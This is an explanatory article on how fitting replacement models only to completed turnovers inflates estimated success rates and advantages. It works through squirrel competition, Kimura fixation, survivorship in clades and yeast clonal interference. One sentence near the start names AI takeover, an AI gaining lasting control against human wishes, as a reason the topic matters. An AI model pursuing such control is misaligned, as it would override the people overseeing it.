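# Selection bias in replacement models fitted only to completed turnovers

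## What is a replacement model, and which outcomes can it miss?

A replacement model is an equation that describes how a newcomer's share rises in a place that already has a resident. Ecologists apply such equations to introduced species, geneticists to favoured mutations, and economists to new technologies. The grey squirrel in Britain is a much-studied case. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) dates its arrival to the release of a pair in Cheshire 150 years ago. *A discrete model for the growth and spread of the Scottish populations* (Gramain, 2023) reports more introductions in the early 1900s. The greys, native to North America, spread through England, Wales and southern Scotland, while the native red squirrel disappeared from one district after another. ShootingUK now puts the reds at 287,000. The Independent's *New tactics deployed to tackle invasive grey squirrels* puts the greys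 at 2.7 million and the reds at only 38,900, but does not name the area that the figure for reds covers.

In this case, the grey squirrel is the newcomer and the red squirrel is the resident. A contact event is any meeting between a newcomer and a resident, whatever the outcome. A completed turnover is a contact event that ends with the newcomer in the resident's place. Estimating how often newcomers win requires a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to compare with the new one, and a base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome within that class. Researchers often calibrate replacement models on completed turnovers alone, which makes the base rate of newcomers winning 100% by construction. This now has some practical importance because arguments about AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's resources or future against human wishes) also draw on past replacements.

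### The logistic equation

Suppose that residents multiply at a rate g and newcomers at a slightly higher rate, g + s. The newcomer's share x of the combined population then follows the logistic replacement equation:

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)

The product x(1 − x) is small when newcomers are rare and small again when residents are rare, which gives the familiar S-shaped curve. The solution is easiest to read in terms of odds, the ratio of newcomers to residents. If x₀ is the starting share, then

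x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] e^(st)

With any positive s, the odds grow without limit, so the share approaches 1 from every starting point above zero. The size of s affects only how long this takes. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 9.2/s generations, or 92 generations at s = 0.1 and about 9,200 at s = 0.001. Because the share cannot level off below 1, fitting this equation to a rising series assumes full replacement from the start. Adding a ceiling c, as in dx/dt = s x(1 − x/c), makes the share level off at c instead. But c must also be estimated, and if the newcomer reached 100% in every case used for the fit, the estimate will be c = 1.

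In population genetics, x is the frequency of a genetic variant, and s is its selection coefficient, the proportional reproductive advantage it confers per generation. A selective sweep is the rise of a favoured variant through a population, and the variant reaches fixation when it makes up the whole population. Messer and Neher (2012), in *Estimating the Strength of Selective Sweeps from Deep Population Diversity Data*, model a sweep with the logistic curve. They start the curve at a frequency of about 1/(2Ns), where N is the population size, because chance can still eliminate the variant below that level. For a 1% advantage, this is 50 copies. A single new copy has only about a 2s chance of getting that far, so of a hundred separate mutations that each confer a 1% advantage, about ninety-eight die out.

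The logistic curve leaves out those ninety-eight, and so did Messer and Neher's simulations. Their program placed a favourable mutation in one randomly chosen individual. If the mutation disappeared by chance, the program reset the population and placed it again, until a sweep succeeded. This suited their purpose of estimating the strength of sweeps that have already happened. The procedure is also an unusually clear example of conditioning on completion, which means analysing only the cases that ended in replacement. The number of failed attempts can't be worked out from the finished runs.

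### Two populations in competition

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations follow numbers instead of shares, and in them each population limits its own growth as well as the other's. For N newcomers and R residents:

dN/dt = r_N N [1 − (N + bR)/K_N]

dR/dt = r_R R [1 − (R + aN)/K_R]

K_N and K_R are carrying capacities, the numbers at which each population would level off alone. The growth rates r_N and r_R apply when both populations are small. The coefficient a is the effect of one newcomer on the residents, counted in residents, so at a = 2 each newcomer uses up room for two residents. The coefficient b is the effect of one resident on the newcomers.

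The outcome depends on whether each population can grow from small numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity. A few newcomers among K_R residents will increase if K_N > bK_R. A few remaining residents among K_N newcomers will recover if K_R > aK_N. Each condition may hold or fail, so there are four combinations. The growth rates appear in neither condition. They affect how quickly the populations reach the outcome, but can affect the outcome itself only when it also depends on the starting numbers.

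Gramain lists carrying capacities of 60 red and 80 grey squirrels per 25 square kilometres, an effect of greys on reds of 1.65 and an effect of reds on greys of 0.61. The table below uses these values for the first outcome. The other rows keep the carrying capacities but change a, b or both, only for illustration.

| Outcome | Conditions | a | b | Where the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer wins | K_N > bK_R and K_R < aK_N | 1.65 | 0.61 | 80 greys, no reds |
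| Resident wins | K_N < bK_R and K_R > aK_N | 0.50 | 1.50 | no greys, 60 reds |
| Coexistence | K_N > bK_R and K_R > aK_N | 0.50 | 0.61 | 62 greys, 29 reds |
| Starting numbers decide | K_N < bK_R and K_R < aK_N | 1.65 | 1.50 | 80 greys or 60 reds |

With Gramain's values, bK_R is 0.61 × 60 = 36.6, well below the greys' capacity of 80, so arriving greys increase. aK_N is 1.65 × 80 = 132, more than twice the reds' capacity of 60, so the last reds cannot recover. If a is 0.5 instead, aK_N falls to 40 and the reds persist at a little under half their former number. In the last row, a newcomer dies out if it arrives in small numbers but wins if it arrives in large numbers. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021), which builds the model from the same two squirrels, gives equivalent conditions, rescaled so that each competition coefficient is compared with 1.

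Published models of these squirrels place them in different rows. Okubo, Maini and colleagues (1989), in *On the spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain*, estimated their parameters from field data and suggested that competition alone could account for the loss of reds across large regions. *Reliable approximation of separatrix manifolds in competition models with safety niches* (2014) gives some of the reds a refuge that greys cannot enter, and studies the case in which starting numbers determine the outcome. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2021), in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems*, found that without disease, greys replace reds only where the habitat's capacity for reds is below about 62% of its capacity for greys. Above that level, both species persist.

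Gramain's carrying capacities, 60 and 80, give a ratio of 75%. At that ratio, the reds would survive under Roberts and Heesterbeek's assumptions but die out in the equations above with Gramain's coefficients. The results differ because Roberts and Heesterbeek let a, the pressure of greys on reds, shrink as the habitat becomes equally suitable for both, whereas Gramain uses 1.65 everywhere. (Gramain's full model adds dispersal and forest type, and he concludes from it that Scotland can avoid losing all its reds.) Allowing four outcomes in the equations is therefore a limited safeguard, because the predicted outcome depends on coefficients that have to be estimated from particular places.

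### What can happen after contact

A newcomer may fail to establish, meaning that it never founds a self-sustaining population. It may establish and gain ground but stop short of replacing the resident (a stalled replacement). Both may persist (coexistence), which is hard to tell apart from a long stall. The newcomer may also gain ground and then lose it to the resident (a reversal). The remaining possibility is that the newcomer replaces the resident (a completed turnover).

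Red and grey squirrels provide examples of several of these outcomes. Greys tend to exclude reds in broadleaved woodland, but Gramain cites evidence that the two can live together for more than 40 years in conifers. In *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues* (2002), Bryce, Johnson and Macdonald studied one such place, Craigvinean forest in Scotland, after up to 30 years of apparent coexistence.

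In Ireland, the replacement of red squirrels by greys has reversed in some places. Greys arrived in 1911, and reds disappeared from large parts of the island. But by the time of a 2019 survey, greys had almost disappeared from ten midland counties (Belfast Media, *Now's your chance to take part in red squirrel and pine marten*, 2026), though they were still spreading in the south and northwest. Researchers link the change to the return of the pine marten, a native predator. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, tested the link in Scotland by collecting hair from animals that visited baited feeders at 223 sites. Where squirrels had more exposure to martens, greys occupied fewer sites and reds occupied more. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but their study accounted for forest cover, region and the chance of missing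 an animal.

A two-species equation has no term for the marten, so the marten's effect can enter only through the coefficients, for instance as a lower carrying capacity for greys. If that capacity fell from 80 to 36, Gramain's other values stayed the same, and martens left the reds alone, the squirrels would move from the first row of the table to the second. Someone who fitted the model before the martens returned would have had no reason to expect this.

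The selection coefficient can change sign in the same way. The dark form of the peppered moth became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot darkened the bark the moths rest on. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) describes its rapid decline since 1970 as a reversal. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* collects estimates of the coefficient. Haldane's for the rise was 0.332 in favour of the dark form, and Cook's for the decline, from 26 places, average 0.113 against it. A logistic curve with a constant s can fit the rise or the decline but not both.

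The counting unit therefore affects which outcomes the data include. The spread of grey squirrels in Britain looks like a well-advanced replacement when counted as a single event, but individual forests show completed turnovers, long coexistence and, where martens have recovered, grey squirrel retreat. Entering "grey squirrel, Britain" in a reference class as one success discards most of that variety before any calculation begins.

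### Errors of form and errors of sample

Replacement models can miss these outcomes for two separate reasons. One is that the equation may not allow them. A logistic curve with positive s cannot level off below full replacement, so if a newcomer levels off at 40%, the fit will return a small advantage and a late date for full replacement. The analyst needs a different equation, because more data of the same kind will not fix this.

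The other reason is that the data may include only replacements. Lotka–Volterra equations can represent coexistence, but if every case in the sample ended in replacement, every fitted pair of coefficients will fall in the first row of the table. Gramain's work contains a small example of such an omission. To relate forest type to squirrel species, he divided the map into squares of about five kilometres and used those with woodland and squirrel records. He dropped the 919 of 3,694 entries that had records of both species. The resulting curve gives each forest type a probability of red squirrels and a probability of grey squirrels that add up to one, which leaves no chance of finding both. This does little harm in his model, because some of the 919 squares may have been in the middle of a turnover and he used the curve only to guide where simulated squirrels disperse. If the curve were used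 to estimate how contact ends, the omission would have removed a quarter of the evidence.

Social scientists call this sampling error selection on the dependent variable, or selection on the outcome. Geddes (1990) demonstrated it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, using research on economic growth. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments repressed or co-opted organised labour, so the scholars concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth in national product per person between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% in a much wider set of developing countries that included the slow growers, where the slope was slightly negative. Repression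 was just as common where growth was poor. Geddes considers studies of successes ideal for tracing how an outcome came about and for suggesting causes, but argues that they cannot test those causes. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, take the warning seriously for qualitative research but argue that misunderstandings have hindered some of the debate about it. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases, and found that some rules lead to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others.

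The choice of a study's last year can also select on the outcome. Geddes discusses Albert Hirschman's account of inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961 after two years of unusually low inflation. Hirschman suggested that countries like Chile would eventually control inflation, but figures up to 1972 do not show this. Statisticians call it censoring when observation ends before the outcome is settled, and it can mislead in either direction. Thirty years of coexistence at Craigvinean may be a slow replacement, while an Irish study that stopped before the martens recovered would have recorded a steady advance of grey squirrels.

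Cases can be missing without anyone deciding to exclude them. A reporting filter, the difference between the chance that a success enters the record and the chance that a failure does, can remove them before anyone selects the data. Geneticists commonly find sweeps by the dip in genetic diversity around the favoured variant, but Messer and Neher point out that incomplete sweeps do not always leave a clear dip. Filters can also favour failures. Gramain warns that his squirrel records over-represent reds, because people tend to report the rarer animal.

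### The chance of replacement and its speed

These errors distort two quantities that are easily confused. The chance of replacement given contact is the number of completed turnovers divided by the number of contact events. The speed of replacement, or the advantage behind it, describes the cases where replacement happened. Completed turnovers provide direct evidence about speed in those cases, but no evidence about the chance of replacement unless the other contact events are also counted.

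Even the speed of replacement in one place is a poor guide to its speed in another. Grey squirrels spread at 0.1 to 13 kilometres a year, according to *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*. Much depends on squirrelpox, a virus that greys carry without harm but that usually kills red squirrels. *Disease threats posed by alien species* reports that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carry the virus. A forecaster who took the fast regions as typical would expect reds to vanish from a virus-free conifer forest within a few years, although it is uncertain whether they will vanish there at all. The average advantage across completed turnovers also tends to overstate the advantage of newcomers in general, because those with a small advantage are less likely to complete a turnover and so less likely to be in the sample.

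## How does looking only at winners inflate a newcomer's estimated advantage?

Researchers who know only the completed turnovers can try to estimate the newcomer's advantage by fitting a logistic curve to its rising share, which gives the selection coefficient s. But chance eliminates most newcomers while they are still rare. Those that survive this phase have usually been lucky, and the fitted s includes the effect of that luck, so it overstates their advantage. A standard model from population genetics gives the size of this error.

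### The chance of fixation

In a haploid population of constant size N, each individual carries one copy of each gene. A newcomer variant's share x changes on average by s x(1 − x) per generation, as in the logistic equation. The actual change varies randomly around this average because each generation is a finite random draw from the one before. The variance of the change is x(1 − x)/N, so chance matters less in a larger population.

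Let u(x) be the chance that a newcomer at share x eventually reaches fixation. This chance must equal the average of the chances at all the shares the newcomer might have one generation later. If M(x) is the average change and V(x) its variance, then for small changes this condition becomes

½ V(x) u″(x) + M(x) u′(x) = 0

with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, solved this equation for any M and V. Here 2M/V equals 2Ns at every share, so u′ is proportional to e^(−2Nsx), and the solution is

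u(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura's own example has 4Ns instead of 2Ns because it concerns diploids, which carry two copies of each gene. He notes that the general formula also holds for haploids.

A single copy has share 1/N, so its chance of fixation is (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)). If s is small and Ns is large, this reduces to the 2s used earlier, which Kimura credits to J. B. S. Haldane (1927). With N = 1000 and a 1% advantage (s = 0.01), the chance is 1.98%, about twenty times the 0.1% (1/N) chance of a newcomer with no advantage.

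### Reweighting the paths

Suppose the newcomer has reached 10 copies in this population of 1,000, which gives it an 18.1% chance of fixation. One more copy would raise the chance to 19.7%, and one fewer would lower it to 16.5%. By Bayes' rule, the upward step is 19.7/18.1, or 1.09, times as common in histories that end in fixation as in histories in general, and the downward step is 0.91 times as common. At 500 copies, fixation is almost certain either way, and both factors differ from 1 by less than one part in a million.

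The general rule multiplies the probability of each move by the ratio of the chances of success after it and before it. If p(x → y) is the ordinary probability of moving from share x to share y, then among histories that end in fixation it becomes

p*(x → y) = p(x → y) u(y)/u(x)

Mathematicians call this Doob's h-transform. To find its effect on the newcomer's average growth, write the change in share as δ. For a small change,

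u(x + δ)/u(x) ≈ 1 + δ u′(x)/u(x)

Multiplying by δ and averaging gives the average change among the winners. The average of δ is M and the average of δ² is approximately V, so

M*(x) = M(x) + V(x) u′(x)/u(x)

The variance stays the same. Schraiber, Griffiths and Evans (2013), in *Analysis and rejection sampling of Wright-Fisher diffusion bridges*, give this equation in a general form that also covers other conditions on how a history ends. For fixation, the formula for u gives

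u′(x)/u(x) = 2Ns / (e^(2Nsx) − 1)

and substituting this, with V = x(1 − x)/N, gives

M*(x) = x(1 − x) [s + 2s/(e^(2Nsx) − 1)] = x(1 − x) · s coth(Nsx)

A newcomer that went on to win rises as though its selection coefficient were s coth(Nsx), although its real coefficient was s throughout. The hyperbolic cotangent, coth(z), equals (e^(2z) + 1)/(e^(2z) − 1), which is very large when z is small and approaches 1 as z grows. *Fixation Probability for Competing Selective Sweeps* (Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson, 2008) uses an equation of the same form for a successful sweep. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) applies the reweighting one copy at a time, so its simulation never has to discard a failed run.

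### Where the error lies

The table gives the apparent coefficient for N = 1000. The last column is for a newcomer with no advantage, for which s coth(Nsx) becomes 1/(Nx).

| Newcomer's share | Copies | Chance of fixation from here (s = 0.01) | Apparent coefficient of winners (s = 0.01) | Apparent coefficient of winners (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 18% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 50 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.020 |
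| 10% | 100 | 86% | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 500 | over 99.99% | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Among eventual winners, a true 1% advantage looks like about 10% when the newcomer has 10 copies. The advantage itself adds only a tenth of a copy per generation, but the winners gain about one. They would gain about one copy per generation even with no advantage, because s cancels out of s coth(Nsx) when Nsx is small. The early growth of winners therefore contains almost no information about s.

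Once the newcomer has well over 1/s copies, the apparent coefficient settles at the true one. For a 1% advantage, 1/s is 100 copies whatever the population size. That is 10% of a population of 1,000 but 0.01% of a population of a million, so most records from the larger population would begin after the error had disappeared. The error lasts much longer if Ns is small. In the last column, winners with no advantage still appear to have a 0.2% advantage when they make up half the population.

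How much an estimate suffers depends on which part of the rise it uses. Elyashiv, Sattath and colleagues (2016), in *A Genomic Map of the Effects of Linked Selection in Drosophila*, use a formula for the average duration of a successful sweep. In haploid notation, the formula is

2 [ln(2Ns) + 0.577 − 1/(2Ns)] / s

With N = 1000 and s = 0.01, this comes to about 705 generations, and the newcomer's share is below 50% for about half of them. But a logistic curve with the same s that starts from a single copy takes 691 generations to reach 50%. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to the dates when the first copy appeared and when the newcomer reached 50% would therefore estimate s at 0.0196, nearly double the true value.

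The error almost disappears if the analyst leaves out the phase when the newcomer is rare. Between shares of 10% and 90%, the winners' average growth would make the estimate only 2 or 3% too high. Starting the logistic curve from 50 copies, as Messer and Neher's rule requires for a 1% advantage, also helps. The curve then takes 294 generations to reach a 50% share, which is much closer to the winners' average of about 350.

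Restricting a model to winners can also be the right choice. Elyashiv and colleagues studied how completed sweeps reduce nearby genetic diversity, so they modelled sweeps at positions where one variant had replaced another. Their formula for a sweep's duration already accounts for this restriction. They also estimate the fraction of these replacements that were beneficial, which differs from the fraction of beneficial mutations that replaced the resident variant.

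### A disadvantaged winner looks favoured

Changing s to −s leaves s coth(Nsx) unchanged, because both factors change sign. A newcomer with a 1% disadvantage that reaches fixation therefore follows the same kind of path as a winner with a 1% advantage. Schraiber and colleagues credit this result to Takeo Maruyama's 1974 work. In the same year, Maruyama and Kimura showed that two such variants, if they reach fixation, spend the same average time in each frequency range.

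In the population of 1,000, a single copy with a 1% advantage reaches fixation about once in 50 attempts, and one with a 1% disadvantage about four times in 100 billion. The first is about 480 million times more likely to succeed, but when either does, its path is statistically identical to the other's. In this model, we therefore can't tell how likely winners were to succeed from data on how they rose, however much we collect.

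The same large ratio means that winners with a substantial disadvantage are extremely rare, so mistaking a disadvantage for an advantage is a practical problem mainly where Ns is small. With N = 1000 and s = ±0.001, a favoured newcomer has a 0.23% chance of fixation and a disadvantaged one has a 0.031% chance. If disadvantaged newcomers arrived ten times as often as favoured ones, they would account for 58% of completed turnovers, and a curve fitted to any of their turnovers would show an advantage.

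Looking only at failures biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If the newcomer dies out, the resident has won, so the same derivation applies with the roles exchanged. The apparent coefficient of newcomers that fail is −s coth(Ns(1 − x)), which is about −0.010 at a share of 1%. From that share, 18% of newcomers with a true 1% advantage win and appear to have an advantage of 10%. The other 82% die out and appear to have a disadvantage of 1%. The weighted average is 0.18 × 0.100 − 0.82 × 0.010, or about 0.010, which is the true coefficient. An analyst can take this average only if someone has recorded the failures, and for many kinds of contact event nobody has done so consistently.

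*From invasion to replacement* (Sant and Valentić, 2026) includes failed invasions in its model. Two equally fit variants compete, and mutation keeps reintroducing whichever one has disappeared. The paper divides the population's history into invasion attempts, most of which end with the newcomer dying out. It then derives the exact joint distribution of the number of failures before a replacement, how far the newcomer rose in each and how long each lasted. When mutation is very rare, each attempt succeeds with a chance of 1/N, so a population of 1,000 has on average 999 failed invasions before each replacement. Data on waiting times between replacements include none of this detail.

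### Estimating selection from a single history

Valleriani (2016), in *A conditional likelihood is required to estimate the selection coefficient*, tested the problem on simulated data. He had in mind ancient DNA studies, where researchers often have one series of past frequencies and know the outcome. Each simulated population had 54 gene copies, initially half type A and half type B. Type A was twice as fit, and he tracked type B. He expressed selection as the fitness of A divided by the fitness of B, so the correct estimate was 2. An estimate of 1 would mean no selection, and anything below 1 would make B look fitter.

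He used two models of reproduction. In the Moran model, one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces another, and he recorded 500 such steps. In the Wright–Fisher model, the whole population reproduces at once, and he recorded 100 generations. For each model, he generated 100 histories in each of four cases. The cases differed in B's final state and in how soon after the recorded series he observed that state.

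For each history, he compared two likelihoods, or ways of calculating how probable the observed changes are at each possible strength of selection. The ordinary likelihood treats each change as if the history could still have ended in any way. The conditional likelihood uses the probability of each change given the known ending, which requires the same reweighting as the derivation above.

| Known final state of B | Ordinary estimate |
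|---|---|
| Present but not fixed, just after the series | Near 1, so selection seems absent |
| Fixed, or one copy short, just after the series | B looks fitter |
| Present but not fixed, long after the series | Moran: close to 2. Wright–Fisher: poor |
| Fixed, or one copy short, long after the series | B looks fitter |

The conditional likelihood gave estimates close to 2 in all four cases and in both models. The ordinary likelihood gave estimates close to 2 only in the Moran model, when B was still present long after the series ended. In the corresponding Wright–Fisher case, its estimates were closer to the true value when Valleriani shortened the series from 100 generations to 10. He attributes the difference to timescale. One Wright–Fisher generation corresponds to at least 54 Moran steps here, so his 500 Moran steps cover fewer than ten generations. In a longer series, requiring that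 neither type has disappeared makes selection look weak, because B has to stay at intermediate numbers despite its disadvantage.

These results clearly show the direction of the error, but not how often researchers would encounter it. In the Moran model, a type with half the fitness of its rival, starting at half the population, has about one chance in 134 million of reaching fixation. Valleriani could study such histories only because his simulation method produces the required ending. He also gave both likelihoods the correct model, the population size and error-free counts. He acknowledges that the conditional method requires the correct model, and warns that a researcher without outside knowledge could not detect the ordinary method's error, because its estimate appears to fit the data.

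Another weakness of the conditional likelihood is that it often had two peaks when B had just reached fixation, one near the ordinary estimate and one at a higher value, which widened the range of estimates. Maruyama's result suggests why. In the Moran model, histories that end in B's fixation have the same probabilities of gains and losses whether A is twice as fit as B or half as fit. The two cases differ only in the number of steps without change, which a patchy record of ancient samples would probably not preserve.

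Researchers need no correction if they can observe many histories that start the same way and can end in any way. Valleriani notes that experimental evolution provides such data, and that the ordinary likelihood is then correct.

### The push of the past

A similar bias affects lineages that can multiply without competing for a fixed number of places. Palaeontologists meet it when they study clades, groups of species descended from a common ancestor. In the usual birth–death model, each species splits into two at rate λ and goes extinct at rate μ. A clade that begins with one species has an expected size of e^((λ−μ)t) after time t, if the average counts extinct clades as zero. The chance that the clade still exists is

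S(t) = (λ − μ) / (λ − μ e^(−(λ−μ)t))

Extinct clades add nothing to the total, so the expected size of a surviving clade is the overall average divided by the survival probability, S(t). Over time, S(t) approaches (λ − μ)/λ, so the expected size of a surviving clade approaches λ/(λ − μ) times the overall average, where λ is the birth rate and λ − μ is the net growth rate.

With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.45 per million years, the net growth rate is 0.05 and the factor is 10, because only one clade in ten survives. After 100 million years, the overall average is 148 species, but the average survivor has about 1,475. Someone who assumed that this survivor had grown steadily from a single species would estimate its growth rate at 7.3% per million years instead of 5%. After 500 million years, the estimate would be 5.5%, because the tenfold difference affects the estimated rate less as time passes.

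Nee and colleagues described this effect, known as the push of the past, in 1994. *History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) applies it to the fossil record. In the paper's main example, a clade has 10,000 living species after 500 million years, with an extinction rate of 0.5 and a speciation rate of 0.5107. Steady growth at the net rate of 0.0107 would have produced about 210 species. Half of all clades with these rates die out within 2 million years, and only 2.1% survive for 500 million years.

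Most of the extra growth happens early. A clade that has just split into two species is almost twice as likely to leave descendants as a clade with one, so clades that split early make up a large share of the survivors. Budd and Mann calculate that long-lived clades initially grow at about 2λ on average, or twice the speciation rate. In their example this is roughly 1 per million years, about 100 times the underlying net rate. Growth then falls towards the net rate once the clade has enough species to be safe from an early extinction. The fossil record would show a burst of diversification followed by a slowdown, even though the rates of speciation and extinction never changed.

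This gives an alternative to explanations in which something special happened when a major group arose. Using rates of 0.7 and 0.6 from an earlier study of placental mammals, Budd and Mann predict that growth falls from 1.4 to 0.1 over 5 to 10 million years. They report that this closely matches the earlier study's reconstruction of how quickly the animals' physical traits changed. Survivorship could therefore be enough to produce the pattern, but the match doesn't rule out a real burst. Individual clades vary too much to settle the matter. In the main example, the 95% range for growth in the first million years runs from zero to about three times the average. Extinction rates, which determine how large the push should be, are also hard to estimate. Budd and Mann therefore warn against generalising from large surviving clades without studying small and extinct ones.

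The bias also appears over days. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* follows B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies, as they mutate and compete to bind a target more strongly. Family trees built from the cells alive at sampling show early jumps in binding strength and then a slowdown. The researchers fitted a model of mutation and selection, calculated each lineage's chance of dying out before sampling, and predicted what the surviving lineages alone would look like. The prediction showed the same pattern, so they attribute it to survivorship. Their fitted model of how lineages die out let them separate the bias from real selection.

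Selective sweeps have the same kind of head start. A new copy with a 1% advantage survives about one time in 50, so a copy that survives soon has about 50 times as many descendants as the average new copy. A logistic curve that starts from 50 copies therefore describes successful sweeps better than one that starts from a single copy.

### Winners with larger advantages

The calculations so far give every newcomer in a group the same advantage. Real newcomers differ, and looking only at winners then inflates the average in another way. A single copy with advantage s succeeds with a probability of about 2s, so a newcomer with three times the advantage is about three times as likely to be among the winners. Suppose half of all newcomers have an advantage of 0.5% and half have 1.5%. The average newcomer's advantage is 1%, but three-quarters of the winners come from the second group, so the average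 winner's advantage is 1.25%.

The winners' average is the mean of s² divided by the mean of s, and it grows as newcomers' advantages vary more. If advantages follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the winners' average is twice the average for all newcomers. This difference is real because the winners were better than most newcomers, unlike the apparent advantage that comes from luck in the rare phase. It becomes an error only when someone applies the winners' average to newcomers in general.

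The two kinds of inflation can combine. If newcomers' advantages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1% in a population of 1,000, the winners' advantages average 2%. Fitting a logistic curve from the first copy to the halfway point would then raise the estimate for a typical winner with a 2% advantage to about 3.3%.

Fossils can be used to test for real differences of this kind. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* compares groups of related species that arose before and after a major extinction. If that extinction removed the more vulnerable groups, the older survivors should survive a later extinction better than their age alone would predict. The researchers report that survivorship has a real effect, but so few old groups remained by the later extinction that they had to pool groups of many ages to measure it. To learn how much winners differ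 from newcomers in general, researchers also need to measure the newcomers that died out. They can do this most completely in laboratory populations where they track every lineage.

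## What happens when every competing lineage is tracked?

In a typical evolution experiment, researchers grow the same strain of microbe in many small vessels, regularly move a fraction of each culture into fresh food, and freeze samples along the way to see when each mutation appeared, how common it became and whether it later disappeared. According to the review *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?* (2012), experimenters historically concentrated on the "winning" clones. The dominant theory held that favoured mutations take over one after another, each in a complete selective sweep. Whole-genome sequencing and genetic labels have since let researchers count the losing lineages as well.

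### Eight sweeps in 221 populations

In *Genetic Variation and the Fate of Beneficial Mutations in Asexual Populations* (2011), Lang, Botstein and Desai grew 592 populations of yeast for 1,000 generations and tracked mutations that make a cell sterile. Half the populations had an effective size of about 100,000 and half about a million. The yeast reproduced asexually, so sterile cells lost nothing by being unable to mate. They also grew faster than fertile cells, with an advantage of about 0.6% in one strain and 1.5% in another. Every 40 generations or so, the researchers exposed cells from each population to a mating pheromone. Fertile cells stopped dividing and became fluorescent, while sterile cells kept dividing and stayed dark, so the researchers could detect them even when they made up only 0.1% of a population.

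The researchers lost 61 populations, mostly to new traits that interfered with the measurement. Sterile cells rose above 0.1% in 221 of the other 531 and reached fixation in eight of those 221. That is a success rate of 3.6%, but with so few sweeps, sampling error alone allows anything from about 2% to 7%. In 12 populations, the sterile cells rose and then held a steady share for hundreds of generations. Most often, they spread and then declined as a fitter lineage displaced them. An analyst who had data on only the eight completed sweeps would calculate a success rate of 100%.

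Chance loss while a lineage is rare, discussed in the previous section, explains little of this gap. All eight sweeps happened in small populations where sterility gave a 1.5% advantage. In those populations, a share of 0.1% is about 100 copies. The fixation formula gives a newcomer with that many copies and that advantage a 95% chance of taking over, but the observed rate was 8 out of 62, or 13%.

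The length of the experiment explains some of the difference. Sterile cells initially spread at about 2% per generation on average, and at that rate it takes about 690 generations to go from 0.1% to 99.9%. Mutants that appeared late had no time to take over, and some were still rising at the end, so 13% is a minimum. But lack of time can't explain the many mutants that were already declining.

The completed sweeps would also give a misleading estimate of sterility's advantage. The average initial rate was about 2% in all four groups of populations, whether sterility itself gave an advantage of 0.6% or 1.5%. Lang, Botstein and Desai infer that sterile mutations usually became visible only if they occurred in cells that were already fitter than most. In three of the eight sweeps, the initial rate exceeded 4%, more than two and a half times the effect of sterility itself. In six of the eight,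 the advantage then shrank as the less fit competitors disappeared, until it was close to the effect of sterility alone. An estimate of sterility's advantage from a logistic curve fitted to the early part of such a sweep would therefore include the effects of every other favourable mutation in the same cells.

### Competition between favoured mutations

Clonal interference is competition between lineages that carry different beneficial mutations. Asexual organisms can't combine these mutations by mating, so one lineage can rise only at the expense of the others. A two-sided replacement model leaves this competition out because it includes only one newcomer and the original resident, but when a newcomer loses, it is often to another newcomer.

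A small change to the logistic equation describes the effect. Suppose a newcomer starts with an advantage s, while the rest of the population improves by v per generation through favoured mutations of its own. After t generations, the newcomer's advantage is s − vt, and its odds have changed by a factor of

e^(st − vt²/2)

The newcomer stops gaining at t = s/v, when this factor is e^(s²/2v), and then declines. Lang, Botstein and Desai measured v at about 1% per 100 generations, or 0.0001 per generation. At that rate, a newcomer that starts at 0.1% with a 2% advantage peaks after 200 generations, at a share of only 0.7%. With a 4% advantage, it keeps gaining for 400 generations and reaches about 75%. A moderate difference in starting advantage has a large effect because the exponent depends on the square of s. The calculation leaves out further mutations in the newcomer's own lineage, which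 can extend its rise.

Such rescues occur. In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) sequenced 40 populations from the same experiment at 12 time points. In one population, a mutation in the gene SPC3 began to sweep within 300 generations, then declined as a rival lineage with two favoured mutations spread. The SPC3 lineage partly recovered after gaining a further mutation and reached fixation after gaining another. A study that ended during the decline would probably have recorded SPC3 as a failure.

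Across the 40 populations, the researchers identified 1,020 mutations that rose to at least about 10% of their population. Of these, 253 (25%) reached fixation. This percentage may overstate the success of mutations in general, because the researchers chose populations in which a sterile mutation had already passed 10%. But some of the other 767 mutations were still present at generation 1,000 and might have reached fixation later.

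The 253 fixations were also not all independent, because mutations often rose in cohorts, groups of unrelated mutations carried by the same cells. In one population, two mutations had fixed and a third was on its way, and the cells had gained an average advantage of 4.3% over the ancestor. Lang, Rice and colleagues crossed these cells with the ancestor to separate the three mutations. Two were beneficial, but the third, in the gene ELO1, had no effect on fitness. A logistic curve fitted to the rise of the ELO1 mutation would still show an advantage. Mutations that leave the protein unchanged are probably neutral, yet 24% of them fixed, almost the same as the overall rate. The rate was 37% for mutations in genes that mutated at least three times across the experiment, which suggests that those mutations were beneficial.

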